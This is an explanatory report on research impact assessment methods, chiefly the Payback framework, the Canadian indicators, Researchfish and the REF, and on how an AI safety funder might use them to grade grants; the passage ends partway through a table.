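# Research impact assessment frameworks and the grading of AI safety grants

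## What research impact assessment is, and why an AI safety funder might want it

Research impact assessment is a family of methods for judging whether, and how much, research changed anything outside academia. Economists produced the first such studies around 1960. Health research funders and UK universities later built most of the frameworks now in use. Some use surveys of grant holders, some use short case studies scored by a panel, and others estimate the yearly return on research in a whole field of medicine. Governments use the results to divide up research money, and charities use them to show donors what their gifts achieved.

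AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Philanthropists pay for much of it. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), lists 232 grants for 2025 in the two funds that cover the field. It is hard for a funder to tell which of its grants were good, because several funders often pay for the same team, any benefits from some of the work are years away, and a few grants may have made things worse.

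### How much AI safety funders give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform that hosts public grant proposals, describes AI safety funders one by one as of November 2026. Many of its numbers are best guesses based on public statements.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | funder's stated plan |
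| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | funder's stated ceiling, all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | main grant round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | funder's forecast for its first round |
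| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M | private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | $10M | estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Manifund's estimate |

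The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting because some of these funders give through others. Even the largest entry depends on what counts as AI safety. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. For technical research alone, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a rise from $46 million to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. A funder that wants to compare results per dollar has to choose which of these sums to divide by.

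The grants also differ enormously in size. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began giving money at scale in 2026, had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November. Manifund puts their total at about $3.5 million, or roughly $3,000 each. Coefficient's grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was $160 million. A funder wouldn't spend a week interviewing people about a $3,000 grant, but would be expected to spend several weeks on a $160 million one.

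### Terms, with one imaginary grant

Scholars in the field do not agree on definitions. In *Global Landscape of Research Impact Assessment*, a review for a meeting of research funders, Graham and Hanney (2026) say a standard vocabulary is unrealistic and ask only that each assessor define the terms they use. This report uses the definitions below throughout. As an example, suppose a funder gives $500,000 to a small team that builds a test for whether an AI model is hiding dangerous abilities.

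*Research impact* is a change outside academia (in policy, practice, products, opinion or welfare) that research contributed to. One example is an AI company adding the team's test to the checks it runs before releasing a model. Citations by forty other researchers are academic influence, which only some frameworks count as impact.

A *logic model* is a diagram of the steps from inputs through research and outputs to final outcomes. Here the inputs are grant money and computing time, and the outputs are a paper and software. A company then adopts the software and, as the final outcome, decides not to release an AI model that would have caused harm. Each arrow between steps is a claim that someone can check, and any step may fail to lead to the next.

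*Attribution* means saying what share of an effect a piece of research caused, for example that the test accounts for 60 per cent of the company's decision, while *contribution* means saying that the research helped, without assigning a share. Assessors mostly settle for contribution. A handbook chapter from the training company Fast Track Impact describes the usual goal as finding out whether research made a significant contribution, because research is seldom the only cause. *Research impact*, a review of the field by Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues (2016), quotes a more sceptical handbook from the London School of Economics. That handbook treats impact as a recorded occasion of influence on someone outside academia, and holds that nobody can realistically verify a causal link from one piece of work to a social outcome.

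If a funder knows only that a grant helped, it can't compare the grant's effect with its cost to rank it against other grants. It could in principle do so if it knew what share of the effect the grant caused.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the grant or without the research, which are separate questions. If another laboratory would have published an equivalent test six months later, the research made the test available six months sooner. If the team would have found the $500,000 elsewhere, the grant made no difference, however good the test. The second possibility is plausible in AI safety. The research organisation FAR.AI announced, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, that it had raised that sum during 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Each funder can truthfully report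 contributing to FAR.AI's achievements, but if each claims full credit, the field will appear to have achieved several times what it did.

Policymakers and companies also use research in different ways. *Instrumental use* means that research feeds a specific decision, as when a regulator writes the team's test into a rule. *Conceptual use* means that research changes how people think about a problem, as when officials who have read the paper begin to ask whether a model passed its safety checks because it is safe or because it recognised the checks. *Symbolic use* means that people cite research to justify a choice they have already made, as when a company that has fixed its release date cites the paper in the announcement. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that policymakers use research conceptually or symbolically more often than instrumentally. Instrumental use is by far the easiest to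 document, but an assessor who counts only citations in rules and guidelines will miss most of what policy research does and may count some symbolic use as success.

### Four purposes, and why one grade will not serve them all

Molly Morgan Jones and Jonathan Grant of the research institute RAND Europe gave four reasons to assess impact in an essay in the University of Exeter's *7 Essays on Impact*. *Accountability* means showing that the money achieved what the funder intended. *Advocacy* means making the case for more research money. *Allocation* means using the results to decide who gets funds next, and *analysis* means working out how research comes to have effects, so as to fund it better. They mainly argue that the purpose of an assessment must determine its method, because every method has weaknesses and how much they matter depends on what the assessor wants to do with the results.

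In 2008 the consultancy Access Economics estimated that Australia's spending on health research returned 110 per cent. According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, the estimate assumed that research of all kinds produced half of all health gains, and that Australian research produced 3.04 per cent of that half. The result is highly sensitive to the first assumption. The figure is useful for persuading a finance ministry that health research is probably a sound use of money. It is useless for deciding which projects to fund, because the calculation applies the same assumed share to everything and so cannot distinguish a good project from a bad one.

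Other mismatches are less obvious. A grantee who promised three papers and a workshop, and delivered them, has met the accountability requirement, but the funder still doesn't know whether to renew the grant. Analysis depends on candid accounts of failure, which grantees will be less willing to give if they know the same document will decide their next grant. Using assessments to allocate funding also changes what researchers propose. Greenhalgh and colleagues take seriously the critics' warning that scoring short-term, easily measured effects may discourage complex or politically sensitive research. In AI safety, this could shift proposals away from topics such as treaties between rival states and towards software whose downloads by companies are easy to track.

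The purpose of an assessment also affects how much proof of attribution it needs. Research to Action, a website on the uptake of research, notes that attribution and contribution matter for accountability and allocation, but that recognising the many inputs behind a success matters less in advocacy. A fundraiser can describe a breakthrough without dividing up the credit, but a committee choosing between two teams that both claim it has to decide how much credit each deserves.

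A foundation that spends its own donor's money has little need for advocacy. In their table of the four purposes by type of funder, Graham and Hanney mark advocacy "N/A" for foundations, except towards possible new donors. Trustees will still want an account of where the money went. But such a funder has most to gain from allocation and analysis, because it can move its budget as soon as it learns something, without first having to persuade a legislature or membership.

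The exception for new donors matters in AI safety. Seven of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table accept outside donations, and in 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than its main backer, Good Ventures. A funder seeking donations is likely to use its grades in promotional material, and the staff who assign the grades know this. Such a funder would do well to settle its internal grades before anyone chooses stories for publication.

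### Grading the decision, the work or the effect

"Was that a good grant?" can mean three things, and people who disagree about a grant are often answering different questions.

One question is whether the *decision* was sound, given what the funder knew at the time. The evidence is in the grant file, which records the grantmaker's reasons, the forecasts and the alternatives considered. Outcomes are weak evidence, especially for a funder that makes risky bets. Suppose a $1 million grant has a one-in-ten chance of an effect worth $30 million. Its expected value is $3 million, so the funder should make it, even though it will fail nine times out of ten. If the funder makes ten such grants with independent outcomes, there is about a 35 per cent chance that all of them will fail. With fifty grants, that chance drops to about half of one per cent, so the results of a large portfolio can teach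 a funder something about its judgement that a single result could not.

Another question is whether the grantee produced good *work*: a correct proof, a usable tool, well-trained people. Experts can judge this fairly soon, without waiting to see its effects. Much of what is called impact assessment relies on this kind of evidence. Graham and Hanney summarise a review of 44 assessments for health research funders, of which 82 per cent used bibliometrics (counts of publications and citations), 39 per cent used semi-structured interviews and 25 per cent used case studies.

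The last is the *effect* on the world, which the frameworks were designed to assess and which a donor ultimately cares about. Assessing it requires considering the counterfactual, the other funders and the possibility of harm. Some definitions make harm hard to record. The 2014 guidance for the REF, the UK's periodic assessment of university research, described impact as an effect consisting of "benefits", which included harm avoided but not harm done. Graham and Hanney list negative impacts, for which the field has coined the word "grimpacts", among the matters that need further discussion.

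The three grades can differ for the same grant. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project for a summer programme in AI safety. The programme started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in the field. Coefficient presents it as one of many important grantees that did not look important at the start. Someone grading the effect would score the grant very highly, depending on what those alumni would have done otherwise. Someone grading the decision would want to know what the grantmaker expected in 2019, and whether other student projects that looked just as promising received money and failed. Without any similar projects that failed in the sample, MATS is evidence that early grants can succeed, but only weak evidence that Coefficient chooses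 them well.

Graham and Hanney cite advice to wait at least three years before assessing impact, and the lag from research to benefit in medicine can be far longer. Coefficient Giving, meanwhile, is planning for the possibility that AI transforms the world within a few years. If it does, a grade of the effects of 2026 grants would come too late to influence much. The same urgency has led Coefficient Giving to shorten its investigations, and it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Moving quickly may well be right, but it is likely to leave less documentation for anyone who later wants to grade the decision. Hill's *The fifth A of assessing impact* proposes a further purpose for assessment that better suits this situation. Hill calls it *adjustment*, the use of quick, rough signals of uptake to correct a project while it is still running.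 Hill accepts that such signals might not satisfy someone assessing the project afterwards.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from health

The earliest studies estimated economic returns. In 1958 the economist Zvi Griliches estimated that US research on hybrid corn had earned an internal rate of return (the yearly interest rate at which a programme's discounted benefits equal its costs) of 35 to 40 per cent. A separate line of work, which Graham and Hanney trace to the American scholar Carol Weiss, concerned how policymakers use research. The two approaches came together in the UK, where officials in the health department's research division wanted to know whether the studies they paid for met the needs of the health service. They could not tell this from publication counts. The Payback framework of 1996, which Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney developed with these officials, was possibly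 the first systematic attempt to find out.

By the 2010s, governments under austerity wanted to justify their research budgets. *Measuring research* (Guthrie, Wamae and colleagues, 2013) links the growth of research evaluation to that pressure and describes a shift from judging finished work towards helping to improve research. The International School on Research Impact Assessment (ISRIA), which ran courses from 2013 to 2017, drew on the experience of 450 staff and participants to write ten guidelines for assessors, including clarifying the assessment's purpose, working from a conceptual framework and choosing indicators responsibly.

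Health still leads in impact assessment. One review that searched for impact models in any field found 47 studies, 70 per cent of which concerned health. This is partly because health started early and partly because the effects of health research are easier to trace. Clinical guidelines list the studies behind them, and economists can measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. Greenhalgh and colleagues found more than 20 models and 110 applications, but even in health they judged only a handful of the models robust across a range of cases. They warned that the best models take so much labour that some funders cannot afford them.

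Graham and Hanney themselves ask whether the bodies that receive and use some kinds of health research are so distinctive that the lessons may not carry over. Applying those lessons to AI safety is hard because the field has nothing as settled as the clinical guideline committee and no agreed unit of benefit, and because many of its grants aim to prevent disasters that nobody will observe if the work succeeds.

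## The Payback framework: how medical charities scored their grants

Buxton and Hanney's Payback framework is still the most widely used method of research impact assessment. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that 27 of the 110 impact assessments they reviewed used it. Assessors use its seven-stage logic model to decide where to look for effects, and its five payback categories to decide what to record. Despite its name, the framework does not express benefits in money, unlike studies of rates of return. Several medical charities have applied both the model and the categories to their own grants. Like foundations, these charities choose what to fund, so their experience is a fair guide to what an AI safety funder could expect.

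### Seven stages, two interfaces, five categories

Hanney, Grant and colleagues (2004) describe the version of the Payback framework they prepared for the Arthritis Research Campaign, then the leading British charity in its field, in *Proposed methods for reviewing the outcomes of health research*. The table applies this version to a real grant, which paid for an evaluation of Heartstart Scotland, a campaign that put automated defibrillators (machines that shock a heart in cardiac arrest back into rhythm) into every Scottish ambulance. The grant is one of 29 heart and stroke grants that Wooding, Hanney and colleagues (2014) studied in *Understanding factors associated with the translation of cardiovascular research*.

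| Step | What the assessor looks at | The Heartstart Scotland grant |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 0: topic identification | Where the idea came from: a researcher's curiosity, or somebody's practical need | The British Heart Foundation had led the campaign with money from the public, and its results needed analysis |
| Interface A: specification and selection | How researcher and funder settled what to study | Stuart Cobbe, who led the research, also chaired the campaign's evaluation sub-committee |
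| Stage 1: inputs | Money, experience, existing knowledge | Heart Foundation and Scottish Office money, with the project later folded into the long-term funding of Cobbe's chair |
| Stage 2: research processes | Whether the methods worked, and whether users took part | Ambulance crews supplied data on every attempted defibrillation, and the team regularly consulted them |
| Stage 3: primary outputs | Publications, trained people, better-aimed later research | Papers, and possibly the most significant database of its kind in any country |
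| Interface B: dissemination | Active efforts to reach users | Conference talks; Douglas Chamberlain, a leading resuscitation expert, often cited the study when arguing for defibrillators |
| Stage 4: secondary outputs | Policies, guidelines, products | Resuscitation guidelines from 1992 onwards drew on the papers, sometimes as the main evidence |
| Stage 5: adoption | Changes in what practitioners or the public do | The study almost certainly helped persuade some ambulance services elsewhere to introduce defibrillators |
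| Stage 6: final outcomes | Health and economic gains | More people survived cardiac arrest outside hospital, though the campaign itself deserves most of the credit |

Events were less orderly than the table. The model includes feedback loops, in which later stages influence earlier ones, and this grant had a strong one. Cobbe's team sent results to the campaign's managers while the campaign was running, so the research was changing decisions well before it was finished. Wooding and colleagues traced at least five separate routes from the project to its effects. One was through a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 37 papers, in which a third of the patients came from the Scottish database.

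The five payback categories roughly match the later stages. *Knowledge production* covers publications and patents. *Research targeting, capacity building and absorption* covers a grant's benefits to later research, such as better-chosen questions, higher degrees, careers and a better ability to use others' findings. Both belong to stage 3. *Informing policy and product development* belongs to stage 4, and "policy" here includes a hospital's local guideline or a training curriculum. *Health benefits* and *broader economic benefits* belong to stage 6. Adoption, at stage 5, has no category of its own, so when doctors change their practice, the assessor records the change and counts it towards health benefits.

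The five categories record what a grant contributed to, and can give it credit for distant effects. One Australian grant in the set of 29, for animal models of heart muscle disease, contributed to a research institute's decision to build a facility for genetically modified animals. That facility later informed the development of a commercial one, now a multi-million-dollar business that exports 80 per cent of its services. The grant counts under economic benefits, but none of the categories measures how much of that business would exist without the grant. Hanney and colleagues argue that going through the stages in detail at least lets an assessor raise that question.

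Little in the first three categories is specific to medicine, and assessors have used the framework on a British social science programme about the future of work. An AI safety funder could keep those categories almost unchanged, but would need to replace health with something else.

### Choosing which grants to assess

The Arthritis Research Campaign was spending almost £22 million a year when it commissioned its assessment from RAND Europe. The plan was for 16 case studies of grants awarded between 1990 and 1994. Earlier grants had only paper records, and later ones would have had too little time to affect patients. The case studies were to cover four kinds of funding (institute, programme and project grants, and fellowships) and three kinds of researcher.

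Hanney and colleagues proposed to rank researchers by the impact factors (average citations per article) of the journals they published in, draw shortlists from the top tenth and the middle of the range, and let a committee of the charity make the final choice. They decided against random sampling because most impact usually comes from a few studies, and a random sample of 16 might have shown little impact.

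The later heart and stroke study casts doubt on that ranking, because its scores for knowledge production had almost no correlation with its scores for policy and products (0.13) or for health (0.12). Journal prestige is only one element of knowledge production, and heart disease is a different field, but impact factors were probably a poor guide to which arthritis grants had helped patients. The charity also wanted both to learn which kinds of funding worked and to find "good news stories" for fundraising. A sample weighted towards likely successes suits fundraising much better than it suits learning what works.

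*Conducting retrospective impact analysis to inform a medical research charity's funding strategies* (Hanney, Watt and colleagues, 2013) covers Asthma UK, a smaller charity that was spending up to £3 million a year on research. The team sent a survey to the leaders of all 153 projects that had begun from 1996 and ended by 2006, and to ten former research fellows. Ninety-six people (59 per cent) replied. The team then wrote 14 case studies, on nine projects, two fellowships, two long-running professorships and a research centre that the charity funded jointly with the Medical Research Council. It chose the projects and fellowships partly because respondents had claimed impact in the survey, and it admits that this introduces a bias.

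Wooding and colleagues came closest to a fair sample. They listed 1,347 project grants awarded between 1989 and 1993 by funders in Australia, Canada and the UK, and asked the grant holders a few questions about results. They grouped the grants of those who answered by country, size, type of research (basic or clinical) and a rough first estimate of impact (high or low), then drew at random from each group. Of the 28 researchers first drawn, 22 agreed to take part, and three of those case studies were not completed, so the team found replacements. The final sample had 29 grants: 12 Canadian, nine British and eight Australian.

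### Who gave the scores, and what the numbers mean

The research team had already tried to turn case studies into numbers in the arthritis study, and recognised limitations in its method. For the 29 heart and stroke grants, they recruited a panel of nine, made up of independent experts and one researcher from each country's team. Each panel member rated every grant from 0 to 9 in each of the five payback categories. A 0 meant no payback, a 1 the least in the set and a 9 the most.

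The panel members first rated the grants separately. They then met for two days to discuss the ratings on which they differed most, and rated everything again. The workshop was meant to remove disagreements that came from misreading the evidence and leave honest differences about how much a benefit was worth. Wooding and colleagues report "a considerable level of agreement" even in the first round, but their article gives no statistic for it. All nine members worked from the same summaries, so the agreement suggests only that different people will score the same summary alike. A different set of interviewers might have produced different summaries.

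A funder that borrowed this scale could not compare a 6 among these 29 grants with a 6 in another assessment, or divide it by the grant's cost, because the ratings are relative to the set. The scale also compresses large differences. If the best grant saved 10,000 lives and the next best saved 100, a panel could reasonably give them 9 and 8. A funder that practises hits-based giving, and expects a few large successes to make up for its other grants, would lose the information it needs. The scale also stops at 0, so a grant that did harm scores the same as one that did nothing.

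Fixed criteria solve the first of these problems. In *Supporting evidence-informed policy*, Thathong, Udomaksorn and colleagues (2026) scored 68 Thai studies of the cost-effectiveness of medicines on a scale from 0 to 4, with a written definition for each score. A study earned a 4 for informing policy if the national medicines committee made a decision consistent with the study's result within three years. One researcher assigned the scores, a second checked them, and three experts confirmed them. The team did not calculate how far independent scorers would agree because it judged that the definitions left little to interpret.

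Anyone could reapply such rules the next year and get comparable numbers, but rules this definite have to use whatever is easy to observe. Under "health sector benefit", a study scored 4 if it dealt with the first medicine evaluated for a condition. It could therefore get full marks even if the committee rejected the medicine and no patient received it through the national list.

Asthma UK's assessors used no panel and relied mostly on researchers' answers. Their main numerical innovation was to discount follow-on funding, the money a project's results help to attract from elsewhere. Earlier studies had simply added it up. Hanney and colleagues asked researchers whether the charity's project had made a considerable, moderate or small contribution to winning each later grant, and multiplied the sums by 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 accordingly. The 90 projects had cost £9.2 million, and researchers reported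 almost £25 million in follow-on funding, which was about £2.70 for every pound spent, or £1.40 after the adjustment.

The team says its weights are guesses, but some adjustment is much better than none. *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects* (Rollins, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2020) looked at 16 small American grants, chosen deliberately rather than at random, which together cost $812,067. It credits those grants with $23.4 million in follow-on grants, nearly 29 times as much, with no discount for other causes. Follow-on money is also a cost to whoever provides it. In AI safety, where a handful of funders support the same organisations, a grant that attracts another funder's money may only have moved that money from a different team in the field.

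### How unevenly impact is spread

The heart and stroke study and the asthma survey seem at first to disagree about how often research has effects outside academia. The heart and stroke results look encouraging:

| Payback category | Grants with some impact, of 29 | Mean score, basic research | Mean score, clinical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | 29 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Research targeting and capacity building | 29 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
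| Informing policy and product development | 23 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Health and health sector benefits | 19 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Broader economic benefits | 10 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

In the asthma survey, by contrast, respondents claimed an effect on policy for 13 per cent of projects, on product development for 17 per cent and on health for 10 per cent. Four of the 90 projects had no recorded journal articles.

Most of the gap comes from differences in method. Wooding and colleagues deliberately filled about half their sample with grants that looked successful, counted even slight effects, and looked back over 15 to 20 years. Most of the asthma projects had had less than half that time to produce effects, and surveys collect less detail than case studies. The table therefore doesn't show that four in five of a funder's grants will influence policy or products. Even in this favourable sample, six of the 15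 basic research grants had no effect outside academia.

Hanney, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017) report in *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes* that, in the median programme that measured policy influence, 35 per cent of projects claimed or showed some, with a range from 5 to 100 per cent. The lowest figure came from a later survey of arthritis grants, many of which funded basic science that was only a few years old. The highest figures came from assessments of medical technologies that a decision-maker had asked for. A hospital in Quebec adopted all 16 reports by its own assessment unit as policy.

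These figures only count projects that had some effect, and the size of the effects varies too. When the arthritis assessors interviewed six people with various roles in the charity, most of them mentioned its part in developing anti-TNF therapy, an effective treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Two scientists at a research institute the charity supported won a Lasker Award for the therapy in 2003.

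This is a problem for anyone who plans to assess a sample. If one grant in 20 influences policy, a random sample of 16 has a 44 per cent chance of containing none of them. If one grant in 100 leads to something like anti-TNF therapy, the sample will miss it 85 per cent of the time, and the assessor will report an average that leaves out most of what the funder achieved. Choosing likely successes avoids that but doesn't show how often grants fail. A better design would survey every grant cheaply, write full case studies of the apparent successes, and add a few random cases from the grants that reported nothing. Asthma UK did the first two. The third would also have been worthwhile, because the charity's case studies found citations in clinical guidelines that researchers had left out of their survey answers.

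### What went with higher impact

Wooding and colleagues wanted to know what the successful grants had in common. They combined the five ratings into two, academic impact (the first two categories) and wider impact (the other three). They then set aside the grants with middling scores and compared the high-scoring grants with the low-scoring ones.

All five clinical grants with high wider impact had a leader with a record of engaging with patients or practitioners, compared with two of the four with low wider impact. In all five, the researchers had also worked out in advance how their findings might reach practice, which the team calls strategic thinking. This was true of only one of the four low-impact grants. Among basic research grants, all five with high wider impact had a clear clinical motivation, compared with three of the six with low wider impact.

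Those samples are tiny. If engagement had no connection with wider impact, a split as lopsided as five out of five against two out of four would turn up about one time in six. The split for strategic thinking would turn up by chance only about one time in 21, but the team tried many factors, and some would look this strong by luck. The people who searched for common features also knew which cases had scored high. They drew up their list from half the cases before applying it to the rest, which gives some protection, but the final counts combine both halves.

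The definition of engagement is also a problem. It included contact with practitioners that was relevant "to achieving impacts", and a grant that changed practice almost certainly involved some contact of that kind. Success may also lead to engagement, since committees invite researchers whose findings are already influential. The team describes its own reading of the data as deliberately cautious.

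Other studies support this. In a Hong Kong survey with 178 replies, included in Hanney and colleagues' review of 36 programmes, researchers who had kept in touch with potential users were more likely to report effects on policy and health services, after statistical adjustment for other factors. But the same researchers reported both the contact and the effects. The difference between programmes is harder to dismiss. Research that decision-makers had requested influenced policy in most cases, while research that scientists had proposed themselves did so much less often.

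This suggests that an AI safety funder could ask applicants who is waiting for their results. The question is easy to ask, but a funder that relied on it heavily would turn away work on problems that no regulator or company has noticed yet. In medicine, basic research of that sort scored higher on academic impact than clinical research did.

### What the charities did with the results

Asthma UK used its assessment to write a research strategy for 2011 to 2016. The assessors had singled out the joint research centre as a success, and the charity decided to set up a second one, for applied research. It also concluded it should keep a mix of funding types, and noticed that it had been spending little on research aimed directly at patients' quality of life.

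The evidence for the centre was weaker than the decision might suggest. Of the 15 people Hanney and colleagues interviewed for that case study, 11 belonged to the centre. The team had no second centre to compare it with, and didn't estimate what the same money would have achieved as project grants. It did have outside testimony from four independent experts and a parliamentary committee that had praised the centre's collaboration.

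RAND's arthritis assessment, *The Returns from Arthritis Research Volume 1*, concludes that short, focused project grants provide value, that researchers themselves drive the translation of findings into practice, and that they use flexible money well. These findings favor small projects, whereas the other charity's assessment favored long-term support of leading scientists. Both may be right about their own portfolios, but with 16 and 14 hand-picked cases, neither could show that one kind of funding works better than the other.

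The heart and stroke study produced firmer advice on a narrower point, that a funder who wants effects outside academia should not use academic success as a stand-in for them. The near-zero correlations support this, at least over 15 to 20 years, though a link might appear later because basic research often takes longer than that to reach patients.

### The Canadian version, with 66 indicators

In 2009 the Canadian Academy of Health Sciences published what became the most widely used adaptation of Payback. It built on an earlier adaptation of the five categories by Canada's national health research funder, according to *Models and applications for measuring the impact of health research* (Raftery, Hanney and Greenhalgh, 2016). The academy's panel kept five categories: knowledge, capacity, decision-making, health, and economic and social benefits. It moved changes in doctors' behaviour into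 decision-making, and broadened economic and social benefits to include culture and public understanding of science.

The Canadian framework's main addition is a menu of 66 indicators from which users choose. The menu saves funders the work of inventing measures, and funders that pick the same indicators can compare results. But they don't have to pick the same ones, and a funder can choose those that make it look good. When a Catalan agency applied the framework, 40 of the 70 researchers who answered said that their results had changed decisions. The Catalan team listed the usual difficulties of attribution, time lags and the counterfactual among its limitations. Greenhalgh and colleagues expect the Canadian framework to take even more labour than the original.

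### Cost, and reliance on researchers' own accounts

A small Australian trial shows most clearly how much labour the original framework takes. *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* (Kalucy, Jackson-Bowers et al., 2009) applied Payback to four projects that had each received around A$150,000. Arranging the 13 interviews, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes each, took 39 repeat emails and 19 phone calls. Transcription took three hours for every hour of tape, and coding and writing took one researcher about 15 more days. That comes to five or six working days per grant, excluding the interviews themselves. At that rate, the 232 AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving lists for 2025 would take one person more than five years.

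Even then, the team could describe how findings reached practitioners for only one of the four projects, and it found nothing for any of them on the last stage of the logic model, health and economic outcomes. Documents that would have confirmed an effect mostly did not exist. The team learned far more from talking to the project leaders than from any other source.

So a Payback case study depends heavily on what researchers say about their own work. Interviews with users could check those accounts, but here the project leaders had nominated the users. Six of the ten users contacted gave interviews, and all six had strong relationships with the researchers. Searles, Doran and colleagues (2016), in *An approach to measuring and encouraging research translation and research impact*, add that people remember selectively. They also warn that nobody will measure impact if doing so is too great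 a burden for the activity being measured.

The evidence on outright exaggeration is fairly reassuring. The asthma team checked the guideline citations that researchers had claimed and found the claims generally accurate. An assessment of a regional British health programme in 1999 compared 19 case studies with survey answers and found that researchers neither greatly inflated their impact nor consistently understated it. But Hanney and colleagues limit their conclusion that researchers do not routinely exaggerate to studies where the answers have no clear bearing on future funding. A foundation that used the answers to decide on renewals would not meet that condition. It could meet the condition by promising that nobody who decides on grants will see individual replies, but then it could not use those replies to allocate funding.

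### Surveys, Researchfish and its closure

After its 16 case studies, the Arthritis Research Campaign wanted to cover its whole portfolio but could not afford to do so by interview. RAND built it a tick-box web questionnaire. *Mapping the impact* (Wooding, 2008) reports that most researchers completed it in less than an hour. In a survey of 136 grants, 118 researchers replied, a much higher rate than Asthma UK achieved with a questionnaire that some people found too long. Over 80 per cent of the grants had produced new research tools and 5 per cent had influenced policy.

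A tick-box can record that a guideline cites a study, but not whether the study changed what the guideline says or how the guideline's writers found it. It also misses any citation the researcher doesn't know about. In one of the arthritis pilots, a database search found that a clinical guideline had cited a project without the research team's knowledge.

Answers also depend on how questions are worded and asked. In an assessment of an American foundation's research on physical activity, 25 per cent of the grant holders surveyed reported an influence on policy, compared with 43 per cent of those interviewed, though the questions differed slightly. When the charity Action Medical Research surveyed its former fellows, 30 per cent reported an effect on clinical guidelines. Raftery and colleagues point out that surveys of fellows sometimes cover a whole career, which makes the results hard to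 compare with figures for projects. AI safety funders that pay for fellowships would have the same problem.

Researchfish, an online database, turned occasional surveys of researchers into a yearly requirement. It began in 2008 as a UK Medical Research Council project, according to Williams in *Impact tracking tool Researchfish to be closed down next year*, and the publisher Elsevier bought it in 2022. Researchers record each grant's results under 11 headings, including publications, further funding, influence on policy, and products. By 2016, over 100 organisations were taking part.

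A yearly record has an advantage over a survey ten years later because people write things down while they still remember them. But the system covers only funders that pay to join, so when a team has several backers, its results may appear to come from the members' funding alone. Greenhalgh and colleagues found no independent evaluation of such databases. Researchers also resented the reporting work. Graham and Hanney report that complaints became so strong that officials commissioned a study, which recommended considering alternatives. The main public funders thought the data too valuable to give up. UKRI's *Update on research outcomes collection service* announced a renewed contract and a review of the questions to reduce the burden.

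Elsevier has since decided to close the service on 31 July 2027. Researchfish tells its users that it will delete their data by that date, or 12 months after their funder's contract ends if that comes sooner. Funders may keep using what researchers have already reported to them, and researchers can download their own records. OpenAlex's *After Researchfish* proposes open databases of publications as a replacement, but claims a near match only for the "outputs portion", which includes papers, the easiest thing to track automatically. The entries on policy and products, which researchers typed in by hand, have no such substitute.

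Researchfish will have run for 19 years when it closes, about as long as the heart and stroke researchers waited before judging their grants. So a funder that hopes to observe slow effects needs to keep its own copy of the records.

### One grant, or a whole body of work?

Payback usually starts from a single grant, which Greenhalgh and colleagues regard as a potential limitation. They cite an evaluation of British psychology research that could seldom link an effect to a particular project with certainty. Users of the research had responded to the depth and credibility of a researcher's work over many years. If projects strengthen one another, an assessor who scores them separately will miss part of what they achieved together.

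The charities' own cases support this. In one asthma case, a series of grants to the same scientist led to a clinical trial of vitamin D for patients who do not respond to steroids. No single grant in the series would have looked remarkable when it ended. Much of Heartstart Scotland's influence came from the funding of Cobbe's chair, which kept the database going long enough to dominate the 1999 meta-analysis. In the arthritis pilots, one project was part of a longer series of the charity's grants, and the assessors had to decide for themselves where it began and ended.

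Assessors can apply the framework to more than individual projects, and Asthma UK's assessors applied it to two professorships and a research centre. Including these captured most of the charity's largest achievements. It also made attribution harder, because other funders and the universities had paid for the same people. Hanney and colleagues concede that they could not easily tell how much of the impact was due to the charity.

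The right unit of assessment depends on what the funder chose to fund. If it gave an organisation general support for five years, it should assess the organisation's work over that period, then ask what the organisation would have had to drop without the money. If it paid for one piece of research inside a large, well-funded team, scoring the team's whole record would make the grant look more successful than it was. Funders that back the same organisation would do better to share the cost of one assessment and work out separately what each grant added.

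## How the Research Excellence Framework grades impact

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics and research users grade impact case studies, short documents in which UK universities describe what their research changed outside academia. Universities submitted 6,975 case studies in 2014, when impact first counted, and 6,781 in 2021. The next results are due in December 2029. Public funding bodies use the grades to help divide about £2 billion a year among universities.

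REF panels start from a department and look at what its research achieved, whoever paid for it, while Payback assessors usually start from a grant. The REF procedure would appeal to a philanthropic funder because panels follow written rules to reach a single grade, in every subject from medicine to the arts.

### What a university submits

Universities submit work in 34 subject areas, and each submission corresponds roughly to a department. The team that runs the exercise, REF 2029 (2026), published the final rules for the next round on 11 November 2026. The rules keep most of the 2021 procedure for impact, but drop the minimum quality standard for the underlying research and require less from the smallest departments.

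| | REF 2014 | REF 2021 | REF 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
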